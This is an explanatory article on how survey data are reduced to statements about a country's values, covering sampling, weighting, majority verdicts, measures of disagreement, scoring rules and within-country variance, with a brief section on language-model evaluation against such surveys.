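# How to summarise a country's values from survey data when its people disagree

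## How surveys are turned into statements about a country's values

Value surveys ask samples of people in many countries the same questions about right and wrong, religion, family and politics. In early 2025 interviewers asked 1,037 adults in Nigeria whether getting a divorce is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), which covers 25 countries, reports that 55% called it unacceptable. A list that gives each country one answer would show "morally unacceptable" for Nigeria and leave out the 45% who said something else.

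A majority verdict is an answer attributed to a country because more than half of its respondents gave it. If no answer passes half, the most common one is the plurality answer. The minority share is the proportion of respondents who did not give the attributed answer, here 45%. The verdict on Nigeria matches the survey's figure of 55%, but several people made choices before that figure was produced, and some of those choices could have moved it by more than the five points that separate it from an even split.

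### What the surveys ask, and whom

The largest academic source is the World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981 as an offshoot of the European Values Study. King's College London's *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* reports that the survey has since interviewed over 450,000 people in 120 countries. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and its eighth began in January 2024 and is due to finish in 2026. The questions cover topics such as the importance of family and religion, trust in strangers, and confidence in the courts. Respondents also rate how justifiable they find 19 actions, including divorce, tax cheating and the death penalty.

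For wave 7 the organisers asked each country for an effective sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 if it had fewer than two million inhabitants and at least 1,500 if it was large and diverse, like China or Brazil. An effective sample of 1,200 gives estimates as precise as 1,200 independent random interviews would, so the actual number of interviews is usually higher. The survey population is everyone aged 18 or over who has lived in a private household in the country for six months, whatever their citizenship.

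The European Social Survey, which has run roughly every two years since 2002, covers fewer countries and has somewhat stricter rules. Each country must survey people aged 15 and over and reach an effective sample of at least 1,500, or 800 in the smallest countries. The eleventh round ran in 2023 and 2024. To measure values, respondents are given a short description of a person, such as someone who cares about being rich, and say how much they resemble that person.

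Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, runs a Global Attitudes Survey every spring. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports 28,333 interviews from the 2025 round in 24 countries outside the United States. Pew questioned a separate US panel. Most national samples include about 1,000 people.

### One question from the doorstep to the country figure

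Researchers first choose which people will represent the country. Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025) records that the survey in Nigeria left out the states of Adamawa, Borno and Yobe and disputed parts of Taraba because of the security situation. The contractor, Gallup, worked in 105 sampling areas spread over the country's regions, and a computer picked one adult at random in each household. The omission probably had a small effect on the result for divorce. Borno and Yobe are mostly Muslim, and Muslims in the sample disapproved of divorce more often than Christians did, so the share who disapproved might have been slightly above 55% in a complete sample.

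In the World Values Survey, each national team designs its own sample and a scientific committee approves the design, so methods can differ between countries. The South Korean team left out Jeju Island because it holds less than 1% of the population, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*. New Zealand's researchers posted questionnaires to people on the electoral roll, according to the association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zealand*. That roll lists citizens and permanent residents, so recent arrivals on temporary visas could not be selected.

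The next step is the interview. The Nigerian interviewers worked face to face in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, which in practice excluded people who speak none of them. The World Values Survey leaves translation to the national teams but requires them to cover every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. Survey organisations also choose the mode of interview. Pew Research Center surveys people by phone in France and Japan, face to face in Kenya and India, and mostly online in the United States. It advises caution in comparing results across modes because the mode makes a pronounced difference on some questions.

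Whoever writes the questionnaire chooses the answer options. Pew's staff offered three options in a question about divorce. They did not offer "it depends on the situation", but interviewers recorded it when respondents volunteered it, as 13% of Nigerians did. In the United States and Australia, the survey had no such category, so respondents who thought it depended had to choose one of the three options or skip the question.

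Analysts decide how to count people who gave no clear answer. Neither Pew's interviewers in Nigeria nor those of the World Values Survey offer respondents a way to avoid a clear answer, and World Values Survey interviewers are instructed to record "don't know" only if the respondent says it unprompted. Pew keeps all such people in the total. Its full Nigerian result on divorce was 55% unacceptable, 14% acceptable, 17% not a moral issue and 13% "depends", with almost nobody saying "don't know". An analyst who dropped the "depends" group would report 55 out of 86, or 64%, as calling divorce unacceptable. One who also dropped those who said it is not a moral issue, reasoning that they had taken no side, would report 55 out of 69, or 80%. On other questions, missing answers alone can change the result. In India, 14% gave no answer about homosexuality, and excluding them raises the share calling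 it unacceptable from 59% to about 69%.

A sample never matches the population exactly, so the survey organisation then weights the answers, making some respondents count for more than others. If women are half of all adults but only 40 of 100 respondents, each woman counts as 1.25 people and each man as 0.83. The organisation has to decide which traits to correct for. Pew Research Center weighted the Nigerian answers by gender, age, region and the respondent's chance of selection. It also weighted by education in Kenya but not in Nigeria, although Evans and colleagues found that people with less education are more likely to call nearly every behaviour on the list unacceptable. Pew did not weight the Nigerian answers by religion either. The interviewers reached 660 Christians, of whom 51% called divorce unacceptable, and 356 Muslims, of whom 63% did. Weighting the two groups to equal size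 would raise the national figure to about 57%.

Weighting also costs precision, as does interviewing people in clusters. Pew states the cost as a design effect, the factor by which the sample shrinks in value. For Nigeria it is 1.90, so 1,037 interviews are worth

1,037 / 1.90 ≈ 546

independent ones. The margin of error at 95% confidence, for a share near one half, is then

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 546) ≈ 0.042,

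or 4.2 percentage points, the margin that Pew publishes. The true Nigerian figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 51% to 59%. That is still a majority at both ends, though at the lower end hardly one. The margin covers only the luck of the draw and none of the choices described so far.

The last step before the headline is to group the answers into fewer categories, and this step gives the analyst the most freedom. The World Values Survey asks how justifiable 19 actions are on an ordinal scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). The options have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not mean as much as the step from 5 to 6. Because most readers do not want ten percentages per country, King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) counts answers from 8 to 10 as "justifiable" and from 1 to 3 as "not justifiable", with a middle band between them. On the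 death penalty, King's College London's *UK now among most socially liberal of countries* (2023) puts 21% of the British in the top band and a further 35% in the middle one, which it treats as "potentially justifiable". An analyst could add the two bands and report that a 56% majority is open to capital punishment, or use the top band alone and report that only one in five endorses it.

Pew Research Center's three answer options raise the same difficulty, even though they don't form a scale. In Indonesia, 45% called divorce unacceptable, 27% acceptable and 20% not a moral issue, so "unacceptable" was the most common answer by a wide margin. But Pew also reports a combined figure for "acceptable" and "not a moral issue", which is 46%. The one-point lead is far inside the margin of error, so the data do not settle which side is larger. In a table with one verdict per country, Indonesia's verdict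 would depend on whether someone had merged the two columns.

Collapsing also explains why two reputable surveys can seem to contradict each other. In King's College London's figures from the World Values Survey, 38% of Americans find divorce justifiable. In Pew's 2025 survey, 76% of Americans called it acceptable or not a moral issue. The interviews were some years apart, but much of the gap must come from the form of the question. An American who picks 6 out of 10 isn't counted as finding divorce justifiable in the first survey, but could easily be among the 76% in the second.

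The last step is to describe the result in words. Evans and colleagues call the Nigerian figure a "slim majority" and add that it was 61% in 2013. Writers who reuse the result can leave out the word "slim", and then the number.

### Four ways to state the result

Once the answers are in and weighted, a researcher can report them in four main ways.

| Summary | What it reports | Nigeria on divorce, 2025 |
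|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | The answer that more than half gave | "Morally unacceptable" |
| Average | The mean of the respondents' scores on a numerical scale | None, since Pew's options are not numbers |
| Distribution of answers | The share who chose each option | 55% unacceptable, 14% acceptable, 17% not a moral issue, 13% depends |
| Breakdown by subgroup | The result for each part of the population with a recorded trait | Unacceptable: 51% of Christians, 63% of Muslims |

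The average is usually used for questions with a 1 to 10 scale. It treats the steps of the scale as equal, although nothing in the interview ensures that they are. A subgroup is any part of the population that shares a recorded trait, such as age, religion, education or region. Its result can be reported in any of the other three forms. Reported as majority verdicts, the 51% and 63% above would be identical.

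### The map that places each country at one point

The best-known picture of the world's values is a chart based on averages, which Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. An early version dates from 1997 and the latest from 2023. The vertical axis runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational ones. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, trust and a say in public decisions.

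The axes come from a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated answers. The analysis used ten indicators, most of them single survey questions. The 1 to 10 question on abortion contributes to the vertical axis, and the same question on homosexuality contributes to the horizontal one. Each respondent gets a score on both dimensions, and a country's position is the mean of its respondents' scores. Sweden is far towards the self-expression end, and Russia is near the survival end.

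Inglehart and Welzel report that the two dimensions account for more than 70% of the cross-national variance in the ten indicators. That percentage describes differences between countries' averages, not how far people within a country lie from their country's point, and the map does not show that spread either. Researchers on culture also dispute whether a nation is the right unit for such a map. The points will move with new data, since the European Values Study began another round of fieldwork in December 2025, according to its *Survey 2026*.

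### Why AI researchers took up these data

In the early 2020s, researchers who study language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, began using the same surveys to find out whose values a model expresses. A model that discusses divorce with people in a hundred countries will lean some way on it, and researchers can compare its answers with survey results. They give the model a survey question with its options, record what it picks, and look for the countries whose respondents answered most like it. The surveys suit this work because their fixed options allow automatic scoring and the same questions are asked in dozens of countries. The World Values Survey data is also free.

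The other use is as a target. If a model's answers resemble those of Americans more than those of Nigerians, a developer can try to move them towards the Nigerian figures, by instruction or further training. The choice of summary then has practical consequences. A model that answers "unacceptable" every time agrees perfectly with the Nigerian majority verdict on divorce but poorly with the distribution, because nearly half of Nigerian answers are something else. The paper that introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of Pew and World Values Survey questions for testing language models, notes that it is unclear how to handle such dissent within a country.

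### Describing a population and deciding what to do

That remark combines two questions. One is the descriptive question of what people in Nigeria think about divorce. Survey researchers can answer it more or less accurately, and a larger sample or a better survey question improves the answer. The other is what anyone ought to do, whether a legislator considering a divorce law or a developer building a chatbot, and no sample, however large, can settle it.

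Pew's question, which begins "Do you personally believe", is about morality, not what the law should be or how one should treat people who disagree. A person can think an act is wrong without wanting it to be a crime. For example, Evans and colleagues found that at least half of adults in each of the 25 countries call extramarital affairs morally unacceptable, from 53% in France to 92% in Indonesia and Turkey. Yet most of those countries do not treat adultery as a crime.

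Making a decision from this description requires a further premise, for example that the majority should prevail, or that a minority keeps certain rights regardless of the numbers. People who accept the same percentages can disagree about that premise. The premise that the majority should prevail is easy to overlook when the summary reports only the majority's view. A Nigerian woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may belong to the 55% or to the 45%, and even a perfect measurement of both groups would not settle what the chatbot should tell her.

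## What a majority verdict keeps and what it discards

Suppose that in each of two countries, 55% of respondents call an act wrong. In the first country, the other 45% call it acceptable. In the second, only 5% call it acceptable, and 40% say it is not a moral issue. Both countries get the verdict "wrong" with a 45% minority, although the two minorities mostly hold different views.

A majority verdict keeps the fact that more than half of the respondents gave a particular answer. It discards the size of the majority and how everyone else answered.

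### The same verdict in real countries

Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, which asked about nine behaviours, contains pairs of countries much like the invented ones. On married people having an affair, 64% of Hungarians and 65% of Argentines answered "morally unacceptable". In Hungary, 21% called affairs acceptable and 12% said they were not a moral issue, compared with 10% and 22% in Argentina. Small majorities in Argentina (53%) and Turkey (51%) called abortion unacceptable, but 23% called it acceptable in Argentina and only 12% did in Turkey, where more people said it was not a moral issue or that it depends.

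The same verdict can come from majorities of very different sizes. The majority verdict on homosexuality is "morally unacceptable" in both Nigeria and South Korea, but 96% of respondents gave that answer in Nigeria and 56% in South Korea.

Verdicts can also put countries on opposite sides when the shares on each side are nearly equal. On abortion, 32% of Greeks answered "acceptable" and 31% "unacceptable". Among Poles, the shares were 30% and 32%. A list of the most common answers would show Greece as accepting abortion and Poland as rejecting it.

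Close results and results with no majority are common in these data. The survey produced 224 national results, one for each behaviour in each country, except that Pew did not ask about pornography in India. In 88 of the 224, no answer reached 50%. One answer reached 90% in only seven, four of them in Indonesia.

### Three measures of division

The simplest measure is the minority share, which is 1 minus the largest share. It does not depend on how the minority divides, so it is 45% in both invented countries.

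Fractionalization uses all the shares. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the options, it is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

The result is the probability that two respondents drawn at random gave different answers. The chance that both chose the first option is p₁ × p₁, the chance that both chose the second is p₂ × p₂, and the sum of these is the chance that they agree. For the invented countries:

1 − (0.55² + 0.45²) = 0.495

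1 − (0.55² + 0.05² + 0.40²) = 0.535

Two people from the second country are slightly more likely to disagree, because its minority gave two different answers.

Entropy, which comes from information theory, measures how uncertain an observer is about the answer of a random respondent. Its formula is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

and its unit is the bit. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when all options are equally popular. It is 0.99 bits in the first invented country and 1.22 in the second.

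The next table applies the three measures to Pew's rounded percentages. "Depends" and refusals each count as a separate answer in the calculation.

| Behaviour and country | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Not a moral issue | Depends | Minority share | Fractionalization | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affairs, Hungary | 64% | 21% | 12% | 2% | 36% | 0.53 | 1.43 |
| Affairs, Argentina | 65% | 10% | 22% | 2% | 35% | 0.53 | 1.44 |
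| Abortion, Argentina | 53% | 23% | 16% | 6% | 47% | 0.64 | 1.75 |
| Abortion, Turkey | 51% | 12% | 25% | 11% | 49% | 0.65 | 1.78 |
| Homosexuality, Nigeria | 96% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 4% | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Homosexuality, South Korea | 56% | 14% | 29% | 1% | 44% | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| Gambling, France | 32% | 33% | 34% | 1% | 66% | 0.68 | 1.71 |

All three measures distinguish Nigeria from South Korea, but they don't distinguish Hungary from Argentina on affairs, because the formulas use only the sizes of the shares and not the answers they belong to. If the Hungarians who said "acceptable" had swapped answers with those who said "not a moral issue", the numbers would be the same. A reader who wants to know what the minority thinks has to look at the share for each answer.

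The measures can also rank populations differently by how divided they are. French opinion on gambling has higher fractionalization than Turkish opinion on abortion, but lower entropy. Almost all French respondents are split nearly evenly among three answers, while Turkey has a majority and several smaller groups. Small groups add more to entropy than to fractionalization, because fractionalization squares each group's share, and the square of a small share is close to zero.

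### Options that have an order

On an ordinal scale, such as the World Values Survey's ten-point one, it matters how far apart the answers are. Imagine that half of a population picks 5 and the other half picks 6. In another population half picks 1 and half picks 10. Most people would say that the first population nearly agrees and that the second is split in two. But entropy is exactly 1 bit in both cases, since

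−(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1,

and nothing in this calculation depends on where the two halves stand. Fractionalization is 0.5 in both cases for the same reason.

The political scientist Cees van der Eijk proposed an index in 2001 that takes the order of the answer options into account. It runs from 1, when everyone picks the same option, through 0, when all options are equally popular, to −1, when half the respondents pick the option at each end. To calculate it, an analyst cuts the bar chart of answers into horizontal layers, scores each layer and averages the scores, weighting each by the number of answers in its layer.

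The documentation of agrmt, a software package for measuring agreement, works through an example of van der Eijk's with 1,000 answers on a seven-point scale. The counts are 30, 40, 210, 130, 530, 50 and 10. The smallest count is 10, so the bottom layer takes 10 answers from each of the seven options. These 70 answers are evenly spread and score 0. Six options have answers left, and the smallest remainder is 20, so the next layer takes 20 from each of the six. If a layer has no gap between its filled options, its score is

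1 − (S − 1) / (K − 1),

where S is the number of filled options and K the number of options on the scale. Here that is 1 − 5/6, or 0.17. The top layer holds 320 answers, all on option 5, and scores 1. The weighted average over all seven layers is 0.61, which indicates fairly strong agreement.

A layer with a gap needs a correction, because a gap can mean two camps. The analyst looks at every set of three options, taken in order, of which two are filled and one is empty. If the empty option is at the side, the set is consistent with a single peak. If it is in the middle, the set counts against one. With TU for the number of consistent sets and TDU for the number of inconsistent ones, the correction is

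U = [(K − 2) × TU − (K − 1) × TDU] / [(K − 2) × (TU + TDU)],

and the analyst multiplies the layer's score by it. Ecker (2010), in *User-written Stata Program*, gives the example of a seven-point layer in which only options 2, 6 and 7 are filled. It has six sets of each kind, so U is −0.1, and the layer scores −0.1 × (1 − 2/6), or about −0.07.

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray started from a different idea in 1994. In their model, people feel more antagonism the further others stand from them, and more again if many people share their own position. The index adds this up over all pairs of groups:

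P = sum over all i and j of pᵢ^(1+α) × pⱼ × |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where xᵢ is the position of group i and pᵢ its share. The number α, which Esteban and Ray allow to go up to about 1.6, sets how much the size of a person's own group matters. At α = 0 the index is just the average distance between two random people. For two halves and α = 1 it is 2 × 0.5² × 0.5 × distance, or a quarter of the distance between them.

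Four invented populations on a ten-point scale show how the measures differ.

| Population | Fractionalization | Entropy (bits) | Van der Eijk (1 = agreement) | Esteban–Ray, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half on 5, half on 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Half on 3, half on 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.06 | 1.25 |
| Evenly spread from 1 to 10 | 0.90 | 3.32 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Half on 1, half on 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.25 |

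Entropy is highest for the even spread, where a respondent's answer is hardest to guess. The Esteban–Ray index is low there, because only a tenth of the population holds each position. Van der Eijk's index hardly distinguishes the even spread from two camps on 3 and 8. Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated data in *Quantifying Polarization* (2025). The index did not classify a distribution with two visible peaks as two-peaked until the peaks were further apart. They also tested the bimodality coefficient, a common measure based on a distribution's skewness and the weight of its tails. It often classified a distribution as strongly two-peaked when the answers piled up at one end and steadily thinned out towards the other. Answers to a question on which many people choose "never justifiable" can easily have that shape.

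Some evidence favours the Esteban–Ray index as a measure of what specialists mean by polarization. In *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026) compared polarization indices with ratings from an earlier study, in which 60 researchers rated 15 hypothetical opinion distributions. With its best-fitting settings, the Esteban–Ray index ranked the distributions much as the researchers did, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, and van der Eijk's index did worse. Fifteen distributions is a small sample, though, and matching experts' use of the word does not show that the index predicts conflict.

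The choice of measure matters in real data too. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) compares measures of division across 155 countries. Countries where political attitudes were more widely spread tended to be less two-peaked, with a correlation of −0.31 or −0.49 depending on how the researchers estimated people's positions. The mismatch is partly technical, because an estimate built from a few questions with a few options each can take only a limited number of values, and the test for two peaks picks up the gaps between those values along with any real division. The researchers concluded that their data could not support ranking countries by two-peakedness.

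Neither ordinal index fits Pew's moral questions, because "not a moral issue" isn't halfway between "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Both indices require the options to have an order, and the Esteban–Ray index also requires distances between them.

### Which summary is best under which scoring rule

The most common answer is the best summary of a country in one precise sense. Suppose someone has to predict the answer of a randomly chosen respondent, and a scoring rule sets the penalty for a wrong prediction. The best prediction has the lowest average penalty, so it depends on the rule.

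Under right-or-wrong scoring, the penalty is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. If a share pₐ of respondents chose option a, predicting a for everyone gives an average penalty of 1 − pₐ. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the prediction is the most common answer, and it then equals the share of respondents who chose anything else. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) states this result in general form.

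Gneiting (2017) proved in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* that, under certain assumptions about the penalties, right-or-wrong scoring is the only rule for which the most common category is always the best prediction. An analyst who summarises a country by its most common answer therefore treats all wrong predictions as equally bad. On a ten-point scale, predicting 1 for a person who answered 2 would be as bad as predicting 1 for a person who answered 10.

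If the penalty is the distance between prediction and answer (absolute error), the best prediction is the median, the middle respondent's answer when answers are sorted from lowest to highest. Moving the prediction up from 3 to 4 lowers the penalty by 1 for everyone who answered 4 or more and raises it by 1 for everyone who answered 3 or less. Moving up therefore lowers the total penalty as long as more than half of the respondents are above the current prediction, which stops being true at the median. The average distance from the median is also the simplest version of the measure that Aranda and colleagues propose, the least total movement that would bring everyone to one position.

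Squaring the distance makes large misses much more costly than small ones. The average penalty for a prediction a is then

variance + (mean − a)²,

where the variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. No choice of a can change the variance, so the best prediction is the mean, which makes the other term zero.

Each of these rules asks for a single value. The Brier score instead asks for a full set of predicted shares q₁, q₂ and so on. Once the respondent has answered, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted shares and what happened, which is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Option k contributes (qₖ − 1)² when a respondent chooses it, with probability pₖ, and qₖ² otherwise. Its average contribution is

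pₖ(qₖ − 1)² + (1 − pₖ)qₖ² = (qₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ − pₖ².

Because the true shares add up to 1, the sum over all options is

sum of (qₖ − pₖ)² + [1 − sum of pₖ²].

The bracketed term is fractionalization, which does not depend on the prediction. The other term is zero only if every predicted share equals the true one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if the true distribution always gets a better average score than any other prediction. The logarithmic score, whose penalty is −log₂ of the share predicted for the chosen answer, is also strictly proper, and its lowest average penalty is the entropy.

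| Scoring rule | Best summary | Average penalty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Most common answer | Minority share |
| Absolute error | Median | Average distance from the median |
| Squared error | Mean | Variance |
| Brier score | Full distribution | Fractionalization |
| Logarithmic score | Full distribution | Entropy |

So several measures of division also measure how badly the best possible summary performs under a given rule. In the two invented countries from the start of the section, predicting the full distribution incurs an average Brier penalty of 0.495 in the first and 0.535 in the second. A forecaster who took the verdict literally and predicted 100% "wrong" would incur no penalty for 55% of respondents and a penalty of 2 for each of the other 45%, an average of 0.90 in both countries.

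The differences can be large on a long scale. Suppose that 40 of 100 respondents answer 1 when asked how justifiable divorce is, 15 answer 3, 20 answer 8 and 25 answer 10. The most common answer is 1, the median is 3 and the mean is 4.95. One analyst could use the most common answer to report that the country finds divorce never justifiable, and another could use the mean to report that it is in the middle, even though nobody answered 4, 5 or 6. Each would have the best summary under their own rule.

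Problems arise when the person who makes a summary and the person who scores it use different rules. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price and three forecasters. A statistician who knew how the price was generated predicted its true mean each day, an optimist always predicted 5, and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The statistician won under squared error. The pessimist narrowly won under absolute error, scoring 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist won when error was measured relative to the forecast. Gneiting advises naming either the scoring rule or the desired quantity in advance. The same advice applies to anyone who grades a summary of a country's values, or a language model's imitation of them, even with scores that compare whole distributions.

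### A majority that another sample could reverse

A percentage changes a little from one sample to the next, and a verdict based on it can flip. Suppose that 52% of 1,000 respondents call an act wrong. If the sample is a simple random one, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 55%, so the survey does not establish that a majority exists. Seen from the other side, if the true share is 52%, about one such survey in ten will find less than half. It would take some 2,400 respondents to bring the margin down to the two points that separate 52% from an even split.

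With a design effect of 1.90, as in Pew's Nigerian survey, the margin grows from 3.1 to 4.3 points, and almost one survey in five would miss the majority. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 1.9 points for the American survey of 3,605 respondents, compared with 1.6 for a simple random sample of that size. The loss of precision is greater for small groups that pollsters over-sample. In the survey that asked Americans about homosexuality, the 183 interviews with Jewish respondents gave only the precision of 66 independent ones, with a margin of 12.1 points.

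By this standard, the 51% of Turks and 53% of Argentines who called abortion unacceptable are too close to half to establish a majority in either country, even before accounting for weighting. "Unacceptable" was still the most common answer in both countries by a wide margin, so only the claim of a majority is in doubt.

Sampling error can also leave the plurality answer in doubt. The relevant margin of error is the one for the lead, which is larger than the margin for a single share because a respondent who switches from one answer to the other lowers one share and raises the other. Poland's two-point lead of "unacceptable" over "acceptable" has a margin of error of about 4.9 points before weighting, so the contrast between Poland and Greece on abortion could be an accident of sampling.

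### How the options on offer change the verdict

The other source of instability is the list of answers that people can choose from, which more interviews would not fix. When Pew asked about homosexuality, 39% of Americans said "morally wrong", 37% "not a moral issue" and 23% "morally acceptable". "Morally wrong" was the most common answer, yet 60% chose one of the two answers that do not condemn homosexuality. If Pew had offered only "wrong" and "acceptable", the 37% would have had to choose one of those or skip the question, and the verdict would have depended on what they did.

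People also give answers that are not on the list. In Israel, 40% called abortion unacceptable, and the next most common answer, at 26%, was "it depends on the situation", which respondents volunteered. In Poland, 20% volunteered the same answer. Some people who chose a listed answer might have preferred this one if they had heard it.

Surveys of Americans' views on AI show how offering a middle answer can change the apparent balance of opinion. Roser (2026), in *More Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys from that year, all based on random samples. In June, Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were in the middle. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. The negative share is almost the same in the two surveys, but the positive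 share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's. Critics therefore outnumber enthusiasts by more than five to one in Pew's survey, but by only about three to two in Quinnipiac's.

The middle answer probably explains much of the gap, since Gallup also offered one and also found only 9% positive. It may not explain all of it, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still be more worried than excited.

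All five surveys found more Americans negative than positive about AI, whatever the wording, though the percentages varied. The claim that a majority is negative is less secure, because Pew's 52% is only just over half.

### When a verdict is enough

The stability of majority verdicts is a good argument for using them. The exact shares depend heavily on a question's wording and answer options, so two surveys with different questions may have no comparable percentages, but both may still show the same side as larger. Verdicts are also shorter. A table with one word for each country and behaviour in Pew's survey has 224 entries, while a table with every share has over a thousand. Few readers would take in the longer table, so a journalist or teacher may reasonably prefer the shorter one. However, verdicts on several questions can add up to a set of views that few individuals hold.

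A majority verdict loses very little when agreement is nearly complete. In Nigeria, 96% called homosexuality morally unacceptable. All other answers combined made up 4%, so someone who predicted the majority answer for every Nigerian would be wrong 4% of the time, and no plausible sampling error could reverse the result. Still, 4% of Nigerian adults is millions of people. A verdict also loses very little on abortion in Indonesia (93% unacceptable) and affairs in Turkey (92%).

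No natural cut-off separates these cases from the divided ones. At 80% the majority view is clear, but one person in five disagrees. For most purposes, printing the share beside the verdict is enough, as in "unacceptable (96%)" for Nigeria and "unacceptable (56%)" for South Korea. This shows the size of the majority, though not how the minority answered.

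## How much people within one country differ in their values

Reporting the share of respondents behind a conclusion about a country shows how divided that country is, but not whether the division is large compared with the differences between countries. One figure per country would describe most people in Nigeria and France well if Nigerians were all much alike and all unlike the French, but few of them if the two populations mostly overlapped, however accurate the survey.

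### Splitting the variance

In Pew's 2025 survey, the share calling extramarital affairs morally unacceptable ran from 53% in France to 92% in Indonesia. Score "unacceptable" as 1 and any other answer as 0. The variance of such scores is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of ones:

France: 0.53 × 0.47 = 0.249

Indonesia: 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.074

Both together, in equal numbers: 0.725 × 0.275 = 0.199

The within-country variance is the average of the French and Indonesian figures, 0.161. The rest of the total, 0.038, is the between-country variance. It equals 0.195², because each country's average is 0.195 from the joint average of 0.725. So even for the two countries furthest apart, only 19% of the variance comes from the difference between them, and the other 81% comes from disagreement among the French and among Indonesians.

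The intraclass correlation expresses this split as one number:

ICC = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance).

The intraclass correlation is 0 if all countries have the same average, and 1 if countries differ and everyone within each gives the same answer. It is also the expected correlation between the answers of two random people from the same country, which is how it got its name.

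With real samples, researchers have to allow for chance, because sample averages differ a little even where the true averages are equal. The usual method is a one-way analysis of variance. MSB is the number of respondents per country, n, times the variance of the country averages, and MSW is the average variance within countries. Then

ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (n − 1) × MSW).

If surveys of 1,000 people per country give a mean square between countries (MSB) of 100.9 and a mean square within countries (MSW) of 0.9, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is (100.9 − 0.9) / (100.9 + 999 × 0.9) = 100 / 1,000, or 0.10.

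### Most of the variance lies within countries

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, the psychologists Fischer and Schwartz (2011) asked how much countries differ in their values and how much people within a country agree on them. They used three data sets with different questionnaires so that the result would not depend on any one questionnaire.

| Questionnaire | Who answered | Countries | Respondents |
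|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative samples | 19, all European | 42,359 |
| World Values Survey | Representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence ranked high everywhere, and people disagreed little about them. For a value to count as shared national culture, people in the same country have to agree about it and countries have to differ. Only conformity values, which concern obeying rules and not upsetting others, looked like good candidates. Fischer and Schwartz therefore rejected the strong claim that culture determines people's values.

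The intraclass correlation (ICC) alone could not have shown this, because it can be low whether people within each country agree or disagree. Suppose that ratings of kindness have a variance of 0.2 within countries and 0.01 between them, and that ratings of wealth have variances of 2 and 0.1. The ICC is about 0.05 for both, although people in every country nearly agree about kindness and disagree about wealth.

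Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out two artefacts. One is response style, a habit of using a certain part of the scale whatever the question. The other is the reference-group effect, in which people judge themselves against their neighbours. A fairly obedient person in a very obedient country may then report low conformity, which would make countries look more alike than they are.

Research on work values also finds that most variation lies within countries. Much of it uses the dimensions of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who built national scores from a survey of IBM employees. The dimensions are power distance (acceptance of unequal power), individualism, masculinity (a preference for competition over care) and uncertainty avoidance. *Differences in work values* (2014) analysed individual answers on these dimensions and found about 85% of the variance within countries. Country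 explained even less in Hofstede's own data. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, note that Hofstede acknowledged it explained just 4.2% of the variance in the survey responses, and that a later re-analysis found 1% to 7%. These shares are small even though employees of one company should differ less than a whole population does.

Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that had used Hofstede's dimensions. Only 16% to 21% of the variance was between countries, and they concluded that country is a poor proxy for culture. Occupation, with just seven categories, accounted for about half of the variance in power distance. For masculinity, it accounted for 12.8%, compared with 18.5% for country. Age and gender accounted for very little of the variance.

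However, their percentages describe the averages of whole samples, such as groups of students or managers, rather than individuals. The calculation therefore leaves out all disagreement within a sample, and including it would lower the country's share. On the other hand, the researchers merged some countries into blocs, such as Scandinavia and the Arab countries, which reduced the country's share because any difference between Sweden and Denmark counted as variance within a group.

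Taras and colleagues also report that economic freedom and corruption separated cultural groups better than country did, based on the F-statistic. When two groupings explain the same share of the variation, this statistic is higher for the one with fewer categories. Moreover, corruption and economic freedom are traits of countries, so sorting people by them puts similar countries together and is much less of an alternative to nationality than sorting by occupation.

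### The case for nations

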